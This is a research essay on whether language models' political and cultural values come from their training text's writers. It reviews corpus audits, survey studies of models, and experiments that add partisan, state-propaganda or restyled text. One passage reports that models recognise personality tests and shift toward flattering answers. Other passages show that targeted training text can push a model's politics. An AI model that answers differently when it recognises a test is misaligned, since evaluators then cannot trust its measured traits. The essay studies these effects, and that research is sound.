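The researchers also asked models for their own stances on the eight issues and compared the answers with the documents. Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset from its training, the average correlation was 0.88. The correlation was 0.91 or 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and 0.96 after that model was trained on example conversations. For Pythia, an older model trained on the Pile, it was 0.66, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, partly because Pythia often failed to give a usable answer.

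Each of these correlations is based on only eight points, one for each issue. Even the correlation of 0.88 for Falcon, a model trained on RefinedWeb, has a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98.

The choice of issues also makes a high correlation easy to get. The left-leaning position is support on four of them and opposition on the other four, so any corpus or model that leans left on all eight will have four positive scores and four negative ones. Suppose a corpus scores +0.2 on two of the first four issues and +0.6 on the other two, with the same numbers below zero for the remaining four. Suppose a model has the same set of scores and leans the same way on every issue, but the strength of the corpus's stance on an issue doesn't predict the strength of the model's. The correlation is still 0.8. Most of the 0.88 could therefore come from the fact that both lean left.

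There is some sign of a closer match, though only on one issue out of eight. Policing and criminal justice had the weakest stance in most of the datasets and also in most of the models' answers.

A close match between a model's stances and those of its training corpus is also weak evidence that the model learned its views there, because the corpora resemble one another. The stances in RefinedWeb, Falcon's training corpus, have a correlation of 0.956 with those in Dolma 3, which Falcon was not trained on. Since Falcon's stances have a correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb's, their correlation with Dolma 3's must be at least 0.70.

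Even a perfect correlation would not rule out post-training as an explanation for a chatbot's lean. Post-training cannot explain the base models' answers, which already leaned the same way, but those answers were weak and inconsistent. The researchers describe their results as an association.

### Text written by earlier models

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 percent of usable web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. Among English-only pages, the share was 33 percent. The overall share had risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, nearly twice as fast as in the previous two years.

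Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, put the figure much lower, at 10 percent of English pages in July 2026. Both teams used Common Crawl and a detector called Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages it flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English, adjusted for false alarms and missed AI text, and left out very short pages. The estimate depends heavily on how often detectors miss AI text, and a share anywhere from a tenth to a third of English pages seems possible.

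The estimates for new text are closer together. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although Pew Research Center notes that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a different archive and estimated that about 35 percent of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

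AI text is most common on obscure commercial sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it makes up 27.5 percent of pages on the least-linked domains, 11.6 percent on the most-linked, and only about 6 percent on American university and government domains. Developers who favour well-known institutions will therefore collect less of it unintentionally, but they add it back if they train on web pages rewritten by a language model.

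Chatbot-written text could carry an older skew into new training corpora, because the chatbots learned from what people wrote years earlier. Suppose that human text on some question once split 60–40, and that a chatbot trained on it exaggerates the majority to 69–31, as a temperature of one half would do. People then change their minds, and their new text splits 45–55. If the chatbot writes a quarter of the text in the next corpus, that corpus splits 51–49, still in favor of the old majority.

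Repeated training can also increase a skew even when people's views stay the same. Suppose that human text always divides 60–40, that AI writes a quarter of each new corpus, and that every model exaggerates its corpus in the same way. The split grows with each generation but levels off at about 64–36, or at 75–25 if AI writes half of each corpus. In this example, human text limits the skew, but less so as its share of the corpus falls.

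It is unknown whether this is happening to political opinions. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written websites were 33 percent more alike in meaning than other websites and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They found no significant evidence that the spread of AI text had made writing styles more uniform or facts less accurate, and they did not measure political lean. Some AI text, such as a description of a hair salon, adds to the AI share of the web without teaching a model anything about political issues like taxation.

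AI text also makes it harder to identify the source of a model's values. Earlier chatbots got some of their style, and perhaps some of their opinions, from post-training. When their text enters a new corpus, the next base model can learn those opinions during pretraining. A leaning in a recent base model is therefore weaker evidence about human writers than the same leaning in a model from 2020.

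### The missing measurement of openness

None of the audits described here measured the openness of a corpus's authors. Lucy and colleagues came closest by recording occupations. They identified a social role for about 2 million people with personal websites, and about 1.1 million of them had a role in the arts, design, entertainment, sport or media.

These people may resemble professional writers, who are probably half to one standard deviation more open than average. If they do, and everyone else with a personal website is average, website owners as a group would be about a quarter to half a standard deviation more open than the public. This estimate is rough, because someone who calls herself an artist on a website may have a different job, and the category includes athletes as well as novelists. It also covers only individuals' sites, before any filtering, and organisations run most of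 the sites in the collection.

Researchers could use existing technology to test directly whether filters favor writers with certain personality traits. They could invite the owners of a random sample of personal websites to take a standard personality questionnaire, run the usual filters on their pages, and compare the people whose pages pass with those whose pages fail. If the owners also answered questions about policy, the researchers could compare the owners' actual opinions with the labels that classifiers give to their documents.

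## What models answer when given surveys made for people

Researchers have surveyed language models far more often than they have surveyed the people who wrote the training text. If premise 5 is right and a model expresses its writers' views by default, its answers should resemble those of open, well-educated people. Nearly all the models surveyed had been through post-training, which could produce this resemblance by itself. But if the resemblance were missing, that would cast serious doubt on the argument as a whole.

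### Models on the map of world values

The World Values Survey has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. Social scientists use ten of its questions, listed in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), to place countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and draws on questions about God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and whether children should learn obedience or independence. The other runs from "survival" values, which put security first, to "self-expression" values. According to *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), this axis covers happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, homosexuality, and whether security matters more than having a say.

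In June 2026, The Economist published the results of giving the survey to 25 leading models. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes the article at length, reports that most models landed in the same secular, self-expressive corner of the map as the Western democracies, and generally further into it. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was an exception. It scored high on self-expression but was more traditional than nearly every country.

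Authors with ordinary Western opinions could produce a model that looks more Western than the West. A country's position on the map is an average over people who disagree, whereas a model can give the majority's answer every time. Suppose that 70 percent of a country's people rate the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10 and the rest rate it 1. The country's average is 7.3, but a model that always gives the most common answer scores 10.

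Some of the ten questions also make little sense for a language model, which has no nationality to be proud of and has never signed a petition. It can only answer as some character would, and post-training probably has a large influence on which character that is.

The models also differed widely from one another. Tunguz (2026), in *AI Worldviews*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are almost in the same place on The Economist's map. Yet R1 and another DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, are at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis. Tunguz attributes the similarity to shared training text and similar human raters, and the difference to post-training. These are guesses, but the difference between the two DeepSeek models is hard to explain only by who writes the text. The people who write on the web cannot have changed that much between the two models,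 although DeepSeek's selection of their text could have.

The Economist also asked the models questions from a regular survey of American voters. All the models' answers were closer to those of Joe Biden's 2020 voters than to those of Donald Trump's. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model. Grok was as liberal as the rest on social issues but nearer the centre on economics, which is compatible with its traditional position on the map if that position comes mainly from questions about God, authority and national pride. When The Economist asked whether very rich people usually deserve their success, Grok mostly agreed, DeepSeek disagreed, and ChatGPT and Claude were in between. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) found that models from different companies and countries also differ in how favourably they rate world leaders.

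The political lean of recent models seems fairly stable. Critics of such tests often object that small changes in wording or format can change a model's answers, and the evidence on this is mixed. Antipov (2026), in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, describes a political test that 16 leading models took dozens of times. Their answers were mostly left-wing and libertarian, and changing the order and wording of the questions made little difference.

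### Whose opinions the answers resemble

In an early comparison, *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) treated one of OpenAI's GPT models as another country in the World Values Survey. They collected 1,000 answers to each question from the model and compared them with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain and Germany. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across 49 nations, GPT's answers tended to be less similar to a country's the more that country differed culturally from the United States (a correlation of −0.70).

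Similarity to GPT also correlated with national income per head (0.85) and the share of people online (0.69). If web access were the main reason some nations shape models more than others, we might expect internet use to be the better predictor. This is only a weak test, because the share of people online does not measure how much they write or in what language.

Atari and colleagues also gave GPT a task that doesn't involve opinions. They asked which two of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", belong together. People in Western countries more often pair "hair" with "beard", which is the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere more often pair it with "shampoo", which is used on hair. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. A company has little reason to train a model towards either answer, so this result is stronger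 evidence of the training text's influence than any answer about abortion or religion.

*AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026) reports that the team later repeated the survey with newer models and with questions in Spanish, and the results hardly changed. Asking in English therefore doesn't fully explain the Western lean. Atari thinks both the training text and human feedback contribute to it.

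Models from Chinese companies provide a harder test, because the Chinese government requires them to embody socialist values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models with those of thousands of people from the two countries, using 36 statements about moral values and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

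On the World Values Survey questions, the results imply that the gap in similarity was about 0.32 for American models and 0.29 for Chinese ones, on a scale where 1 means identical answer patterns, so a model's country of origin changed the gap by only about 10%. Asking in Chinese or telling a model it was a Chinese citizen also made little difference.

The questions about homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and taking government benefits without being entitled to them contributed most to the gap. The models and the Americans were more accepting of the first two than the Chinese participants were, and less accepting of the other two. But removing any one of these questions narrowed the gap by at most about a tenth, so the resemblance to Americans does not depend on a single issue. Five models would not answer some of the questions, including the one on abortion, and Haslett and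 colleagues had to leave them out of the main comparison.

When a study compares only two countries, a model whose answers look American may just be giving Western ones. *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* (McIntyre, 2026) reports on tests by Transformer Lab, an AI company in Toronto. Leading models tended to match Canadian public opinion better than American opinion on a range of social and political questions. Americans surely wrote far more of the training text than Canadians did, so the models are not reflecting each country's opinion in proportion to how much text it produced. The Americans who write most may have views closer to the average Canadian's than to the average American's. Post-training that favours moderate or inoffensive answers could also produce this result.

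In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) found a similar divergence from the American public on moral judgements. He asked 21 models from six companies to rate the wrongness of 116 short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers or a girl taking the family car after her curfew. A representative sample of Americans had rated the same scenes for a 2015 study. The models ranked the types of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people did. But they tended to judge cruelty, unfairness and coercion more harshly than people did, and disloyalty, disobedience and offences against purity more leniently, much as American liberals do compared with conservatives.

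At almost every company, the judgements of larger and more capable models were further from the public's. Writers' values could explain this if larger models reproduce their corpora more faithfully, since the people who write a corpus are not a cross-section of the public. But the more capable models also tend to be newer and to have had more post-training, and the public's judgements may have changed since 2015. Models and people differed most on loyalty. Kirgis suggests this is because scenes about loyalty often set it against honesty, and companies deliberately train models to be honest.

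### Asking in other languages

If models absorb their writers' views, they might answer differently in languages whose writers hold different views. To test this on a small scale, Piper wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, paid translators to put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in each language. One question was whether people who dress or identify as the opposite sex deserve the same treatment as anyone else. The models often declined to answer, but when they answered, they usually agreed strongly. In the actual survey, only 12 percent of people strongly agree.

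Some answers did vary by language, but culture could not always explain the differences. When Piper asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT listed good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. This fits a stereotype about Chinese values, but DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance in Chinese.

Piper also noticed that Claude worked through a question in English before translating its answer. If other models do the same, a question in Hindi mostly tests what the model learned from English, and the uniform answers are weak evidence about what Hindi text contains.

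Han and Liu reached a different conclusion in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*. They put 260 World Values Survey questions to four models in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and found that answers depended more on the language than on the model. With many more questions than Piper, they could detect smaller shifts. Both findings can be true, because answers in English and Chinese can differ reliably while remaining liberal by world standards.

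Even when models' answers differ reliably between languages, the differences may not follow the opinions of each language's speakers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) examined which position 11 models treated as politically neutral on each of 14 topics. That position shifted with the prompt's language, but no language had a consistent lean across topics. After correction for the number of tests, the shifts did not track speakers' answers to the World Values Survey on any topic. This counts against the idea that models inherit the views of a language's speakers, though the people who write most in a language may differ from its other speakers.

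A clearer pattern appears where governments control what people publish. According to an Economist article quoted by Why Evolution Is True, Hannah Waight and colleagues found that, for countries with a less free press, models' answers favour the government more in the country's language than in English.

### Openness and the wish to look good

Tests of models' openness give much less stable results than tests of their opinions. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) gave several models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many questions each model saw at once. GPT-4's scores changed considerably.

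| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Change, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Scores on every trait moved in the direction that people generally find more attractive. Given as few as five questions, GPT-4 correctly identified them as coming from a personality test more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that the questions came from a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five questions at once. Reversing the wording of every item reduced the shift by more than half but did not remove it, so a tendency to agree with statements explains only part of the shift.

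The change is large enough to reverse the conclusion about openness. In the Israeli study of Wikipedia, non-members averaged about 3.6 for openness on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 would look less open than them in one version of the test and considerably more open in the other, though the comparison is rough because the questionnaires differ. All eight models that Salecha and colleagues tested shifted towards attractive answers. These models are old now, but the effect was generally larger in the newer and bigger of the eight.

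Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, designed a questionnaire to reduce self-flattering answers. They paired statements about different traits that were almost equally flattering, and asked which described the respondent better. Nine models answered in the roles of 50 invented people with known personalities, under instructions either to be honest or to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress changed scores on ordinary rating scales a great deal, but it changed scores on the paired statements much less, and these still largely reflected the invented personalities.

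This is a promising way to test openness, but the experiment measured the roles the models played rather than their default character. Okada and colleagues also removed two statements about voting, a kind of statement that can raise liberals' openness scores.

Models also differ in openness. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave the 60-statement BFI-2 to six small models and found significant differences in openness. Changing how much randomness the models used in choosing words had almost no effect on openness. A researcher interviewed by the Smith School of Business compared chatbots' values as of February 2025. Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek put more weight on following rules, while others put more on self-direction in thought and action, which is closer to openness. If openness came mainly from web text that all the companies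 use, we would expect the models to be more alike.

Instructions can also change the trait. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that asking a model for high openness clearly raised the openness of its dialogue. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou told their models to respond as if they were human, so the differences they found may depend partly on what sort of human each model imitated.

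A more basic objection is that a questionnaire designed for people may not measure a trait in a model. Psychologists trust these tests because people's scores tend to match how they behave elsewhere. Salecha and colleagues found that a model's answers can be consistent with one another, but a model that has recognised the test could give consistent answers without behaving that way elsewhere. A better test is whether the model's ordinary writing shows the same trait.

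### Ordinary writing and real conversations

In *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025) had six models reply to open-ended Reddit posts. An automatic classifier scored the replies and more than 11,000 comments by Reddit users for signs of each Big Five trait. The researchers describe the models' openness as slightly higher than people's. The models' average openness scores ranged from 0.440 to 0.484, compared with 0.425 for the human comments.

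The human comments varied little, however, with a standard deviation of 0.061. The models' replies were more open than those comments by between a quarter of a standard deviation and nearly a full one. The comments came from people who write on Reddit, not from the general public. If the classifier is right, models write more openly than one of the groups that supplied their training text.

The same replies scored higher on agreeableness by about 0.3 to 1.7 standard deviations, and five of the six models scored lower on neuroticism. So the attractive profile appeared even without a personality test, except that extraversion was close to the human average. The classifier's scores may partly reflect style, since it was trained on Reddit comments and could rate polished prose as curiosity. The prompt also told the models to behave like several social media users, which could have affected the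 results.

Models' high agreeableness scores do not fit the available evidence about writers. Wikipedia members scored lower on agreeableness than other people, and heavy Reddit commenters seemed more tolerant of conflict. Training models to be helpful and polite is a more likely cause of their high scores. If that training changed agreeableness this much, it could have raised openness too.

Models' values can also be tested in real conversations, without an artificial prompt. In *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), Anthropic had Claude label the values that Claude expressed in 309,815 conversations where users gave it subjective tasks. The sample covered three Claude models and 20 languages. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the user's own values, Anthropic summarised the labels on four axes, including warmth against rigour and depth against brevity.

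Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic does not know why, but it suggests that professional writing may make up more of the training text in some languages than in others. If so, some of the difference would come from who writes in each language, as the argument predicts. But Anthropic also suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data.

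None of the four axes measures openness or political lean. The closest to openness is depth, which includes nuance and critical thinking. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.23 standard deviations towards depth, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards brevity. These differences are small compared with the variation between conversations, and the four axes account for only 15 percent of that variation. Claude was also the judge, so it may have missed values it treats as normal, which might well include the liberal ones.

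### Open writers or educated Westerners

Openness and the politics of professional writers could each explain the models' secular, self-expressive answers. Answers about economics are more useful for telling the two explanations apart, because openness doesn't reliably predict economic views. The Economist found that most models leaned left on economics as well, and Antipov describes models' answers as hostile to corporations and sceptical of markets. The politics of professional writers explain this lean better than openness does, as with the similar lean in the training corpora.

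Openness is also too weak to explain answers that differ greatly from world opinion. Of those surveyed, 12 percent strongly agreed with equal treatment for people who dress or identify as the opposite sex. If writers worldwide were half a standard deviation more open than other people, and openness had its usual correlation of 0.18 with liberal views, about 14 percent of writers would strongly agree. If they were a full standard deviation more open, about 16 percent would. Training on their text would be unlikely to make strong agreement a model's usual answer. Unless that answer comes from post-training, the writers' country and language must matter far more than their openness.

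These studies also don't distinguish writers from other educated people, because most compare models with whole nations. The World Values Survey records people's education, so researchers could check whether a model's answers are closer to graduates' answers than to those of other people in the same country. To separate writers from other graduates, researchers would also have to ask people how much they publish.

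Even if a model's survey answers perfectly matched those of Western writers, we would not know where its values came from. Haslett and colleagues suggest three reasons why Chinese models might answer like Americans. About half the text on the web is in English, Chinese companies may have trained their models on the output of American ones, and training a model to be harmless may push it towards values that Americans emphasise more than Chinese people do. All three would lead to the same survey answers, but they imply different sources. If the cause is the English text, the values come from human writers. Training on the output of American models could pass on the writers' views or those that American companies added later. If the cause is harmlessness training, the values come from post-training.

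Kirgis thinks the clustering of models by company is consistent with an effect of post-training, but his study could not identify which stage of training caused it. Companies also choose different training text, which could also produce clustering. Explaining the distance between DeepSeek's two models on the map would likewise require knowing what the company changed between them, and DeepSeek does not publish its training data.

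## Experiments and comparisons that change the training text

The correlation of 0.88 between the stances in a corpus and a model's answers does not show that the corpus caused the answers. To show that, researchers have to change the text and keep the rest of the training the same. Most can't afford to train a large model from scratch on each of several corpora, so they usually train an existing model on some extra text or study models already trained on an unusual collection of text.

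### Partisan news and Reddit forums

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text. Three contained news articles, one each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The other three came from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit forums. The collections were about the same size. To avoid creating hateful models, the researchers removed text that a classifier flagged as hate speech.

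They measured the models' politics with the political compass, a test of 62 statements. It scores social and economic values separately, each from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right). Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift came from training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit forums, which took its social score from 2.97 to −3.03, a change of 30 percent of the scale. RoBERTa's averages indicate that most shifts were much smaller.

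| Added text | Average change in social score | Average change in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Reddit had more effect on models' social values, and news had more effect on their economic values. Feng and colleagues think this is because Reddit users argue more about culture-war issues, while news outlets often report on the economy. If so, writers influence a model's views mainly on the subjects they write about, and a liberal who writes only about gardening would have little effect on its political views.

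The researchers also split their collections at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and the later text moved most versions further from the centre than the earlier text did. But training RoBERTa for longer, or on more partisan text, did not push it to the extremes.

The added text also changed how well RoBERTa recognised hate speech. For hate speech against black people, it scored 89.8 out of 100 after training on left-leaning Reddit text and 88.0 after training on right-leaning Reddit text. For hate speech against white people, it scored 85.1 after the left-leaning text and 86.9 after the right-leaning text. These differences are small, but they are useful evidence because they don't depend on a political questionnaire.

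The experiment supports the claim that a model can take on the politics of its training text, but it is weak evidence of how much this matters in a normal corpus. Each partisan collection came entirely from sources on one side. In the corpora that researchers have audited, only about one document in twenty is political, and left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by roughly two to one. Models also did not all start out liberal, since the 14 existing models that Feng and colleagues tested fell in all four quarters of the political compass, and RoBERTa began on the socially conservative side.

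### News scripted by a government

State propaganda is an extreme case of a few people producing a large amount of text, although its writers are chosen by a government rather than self-selected. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, with about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted for newspapers or distributed through an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million of the corpus's 190 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with these articles.

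The proportion was much higher in documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3 to 24 percent depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked those sites would therefore miss most of the copies.

Waight and colleagues also report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it compares copies from across the web with pages from a single site. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia articles in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

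To test how such text affects a model, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, a Meta model that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar subjects and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages, using up to 64,000 documents for each. All the versions then received the same English-language post-training and answered 144 questions about Chinese politics. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a version that had received only the post-training, and picked the answer more favourable to the Chinese government.

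If the extra text had made no difference, the versions trained on it would have given the more favourable answer about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the figure was almost 80 percent for questions in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also raised the figure, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original version and the version trained on ordinary web pages both answered that it is. The version trained on scripted articles replied that China is a democratic country.

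The scripted and unscripted news articles were similar in language, subject and date, so the additional effect of the scripted articles probably came from how they presented events. The effect also persisted after post-training, though that training was fairly light and did not target politics. Training a model to discuss China neutrally might remove it.

The effect was probably larger than it would be in a commercial model, for two reasons. Llama 2 was trained on the articles at the end of its pretraining, and more recent training text influences a model more. Its training data also included little other Chinese text to offset the articles' influence. Waight and colleagues describe the experiment as a demonstration of a plausible mechanism, because companies do not reveal enough about how they train their models for anyone to reproduce that training.

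They therefore looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, when given the first half of a distinctive 20-word phrase from state media, completed it almost exactly in 3 to 10 percent of cases, so the text was probably in their training data. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 questions about China in Chinese and English, and had nine assistants compare the answers without knowing each one's original language. The assistants judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent for questions on other subjects.

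The broadest evidence comes from an audit of models' answers about 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. When a country's press was less free, the answers tended to be more favourable in its own language than in English. The team later repeated the audit with newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this difference in favourability.

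People in countries without a free press may also be sincerely more patriotic, which could produce the same correlation. Waight and colleagues found no such pattern when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, which rules out a general tendency towards praise in some languages but not sincere patriotism. Their case is strongest for China, where they could trace the text from a government script to a corpus.

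*Clash of Languages* found that what models treated as politically neutral did not follow the opinions of each language's speakers. Waight and colleagues' results suggest this is because models learn from what people publish in a language, which can differ greatly from what its speakers believe. The argument about writers also depends on this distinction between published text and speakers' beliefs.

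But independent writers may have less influence per document than a propaganda department. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to affect models most when it produces a lot of text on a subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and used mostly in one country. English-speaking journalists and bloggers produce a lot of text, but they phrase their opinions in many different ways, and English is the most common language in the training data.

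### Models trained on old text

A vintage model learns only from text written before a chosen date, so it learns from writers whose beliefs were very different from those of people who write online today. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest vintage model at its release. It has 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Digital Humanities Now's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out that 1930 is only the cutoff for the texts, so talkie does not represent the opinions of that year in particular.

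Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on FineWeb, the web corpus from which developers later selected FineWeb-Edu. They offer the twin for controlled comparisons on talkie-lm, the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where they confirm that it has the same architecture as Talkie and used the same amount of computation. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic tests of language and arithmetic, but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap.

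Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the quality of the text, because the software that transcribed it from scans of printed pages made many mistakes. In the researchers' tests, a model trained on this raw text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised the figure to about 70 percent.

**How talkie answered a values survey.** The Economist gave talkie and other language models questions from the World Values Survey. In the passage quoted by Why Evolution Is True, talkie's answers rated God as extremely important and described it as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". They also expressed a stronger belief in law and order than the answers of any leading model. Most of the leading models gave more secular answers than almost any country's population, so the difference is large, and it is in the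 direction one would expect from the age of talkie's training text.

Talkie evidently answered as a British character, which fits the view of a language model as a mixture of authors. Patriotic churchgoers would be common among the people who wrote its training text and rarer among those who write on the modern web.

The cause could still be something other than the date of the pretraining text. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to answer questions using old reference works and guides, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained it to produce the responses that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated higher. During this stage, talkie's average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

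Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern AI system inevitably influenced talkie. After this training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters answered in the numbered lists familiar from chatbots. But Claude's influence would presumably make talkie's values more modern, so it is unlikely to explain why talkie is more religious than modern models. The etiquette manuals are a more serious problem because they teach conventional behaviour, and a model that learned how to converse from them might sound more pious and patriotic than the rest of its corpus.

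Some later text also got into the corpus despite filtering, and Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Like Claude's feedback, this later text would tend to reduce the difference between Talkie and modern models.

The twin could help to separate these causes. Levine and colleagues compared the two models' abilities but did not report comparing their values, and The Economist compared talkie with leading chatbots that are much larger and have had very different post-training. Researchers could put the same survey questions to talkie's base model and to the twin, neither of which has been through post-training. The two models' training texts would still differ in more than date, because the people who wrote talkie's text mostly needed an editor or publisher to accept their work, whereas a small business such as a dog-walking service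 can now put up its own web page.

**What people learn from using talkie.** Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, randomly assigned 240 people to interact with talkie or with GPT-5.5, a modern chatbot from OpenAI. After a free conversation, participants tried to predict whether their model would judge each of several morally contested situations good, bad or neither, and why. People commonly believe that morals have declined, and participants who used talkie became less convinced of this than those who used GPT-5.5.

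Participants may have found talkie's judgements worse than they expected from the past, which would be indirect evidence that its values are old-fashioned. But the experiment measured changes in the participants' views, not talkie's values. Yakura and colleagues also warn that conversations with such a model do not establish what people in the past believed. The difference between the two groups could also have other causes, since GPT-5.5 is far more capable than talkie.

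**Other vintage models.** Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep modern influence out of post-training as well. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. They built its example answers from passages in old documents, allowing only words from the passage and a short list of common words such as "the". Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions to fit these answers, and a version of TypewriterLM wrote the rest. Because the example answers come from old documents, a survey of TypewriterLM's values would be easier to interpret than one of talkie's, but Luo and colleagues mainly tested its general ability and whether it stayed within its 1913 cutoff.

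Luo and colleagues also mention Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Comparing versions of the same design with different cutoffs would allow a more gradual test, because any inherited attitude should shift as later text is added. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) extends the approach to Classical Chinese, the written language of a small educated elite.

Researchers trained existing models further on books from a collection of 593 works of fiction, one decade at a time from the 1950s to the 2010s. The proportion of the models' responses that portrayed women in leadership roles rose gradually, from 8 percent with the 1950s books to 22 percent with the 2010s books.

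**Why comparing eras cannot test the effect of personality.** The people who wrote the text in talkie's corpus were also a self-selected few, and probably more open than others of their time. The measured correlations imply that selection on openness moves writers' views about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of the public's. If that shift is the same in every period, subtracting the old corpus's average view from the new one's removes the effect of openness and leaves only the change in public opinion.

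If selection on openness were twice as strong today, the difference between the corpora would grow by 0.1 standard deviations. Attitudes to religion and the role of women have probably changed by many times that amount, so the effect of openness would be too small to distinguish from everything else that changed.

Comparing talkie with the public of its own day would be more promising. If the argument is right, talkie should be somewhat more liberal than that public. But scientific opinion polling began only in the mid-1930s, after talkie's cutoff.

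Talkie rules out a crude version of the argument, in which open people hold a fixed set of liberal opinions and any corpus they write produces a liberal model. The opinions that attract curious people depend on their time and place. In 1910, a reader who liked new ideas might have supported both votes for women and eugenics. If openness affects a corpus's politics, the effect depends on which opinions were available to the people who wrote it.

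### When style carries politics

Much of the text added in the experiments with partisan news and Chinese propaganda was about politics. An experiment from a summer research fellowship tested whether a model could pick up a political outlook from text on another subject. The researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. A model then labelled nearly all of the rewritten excerpts politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing.

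Further training on these excerpts made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 significantly more authoritarian on the political compass test. A mixture of half rewritten and half original excerpts had a smaller effect in the same direction. GPT-4.1 probably associates this style with a particular speaker and took on other traits of that speaker, much as the model trained on old names for birds took on nineteenth-century beliefs.

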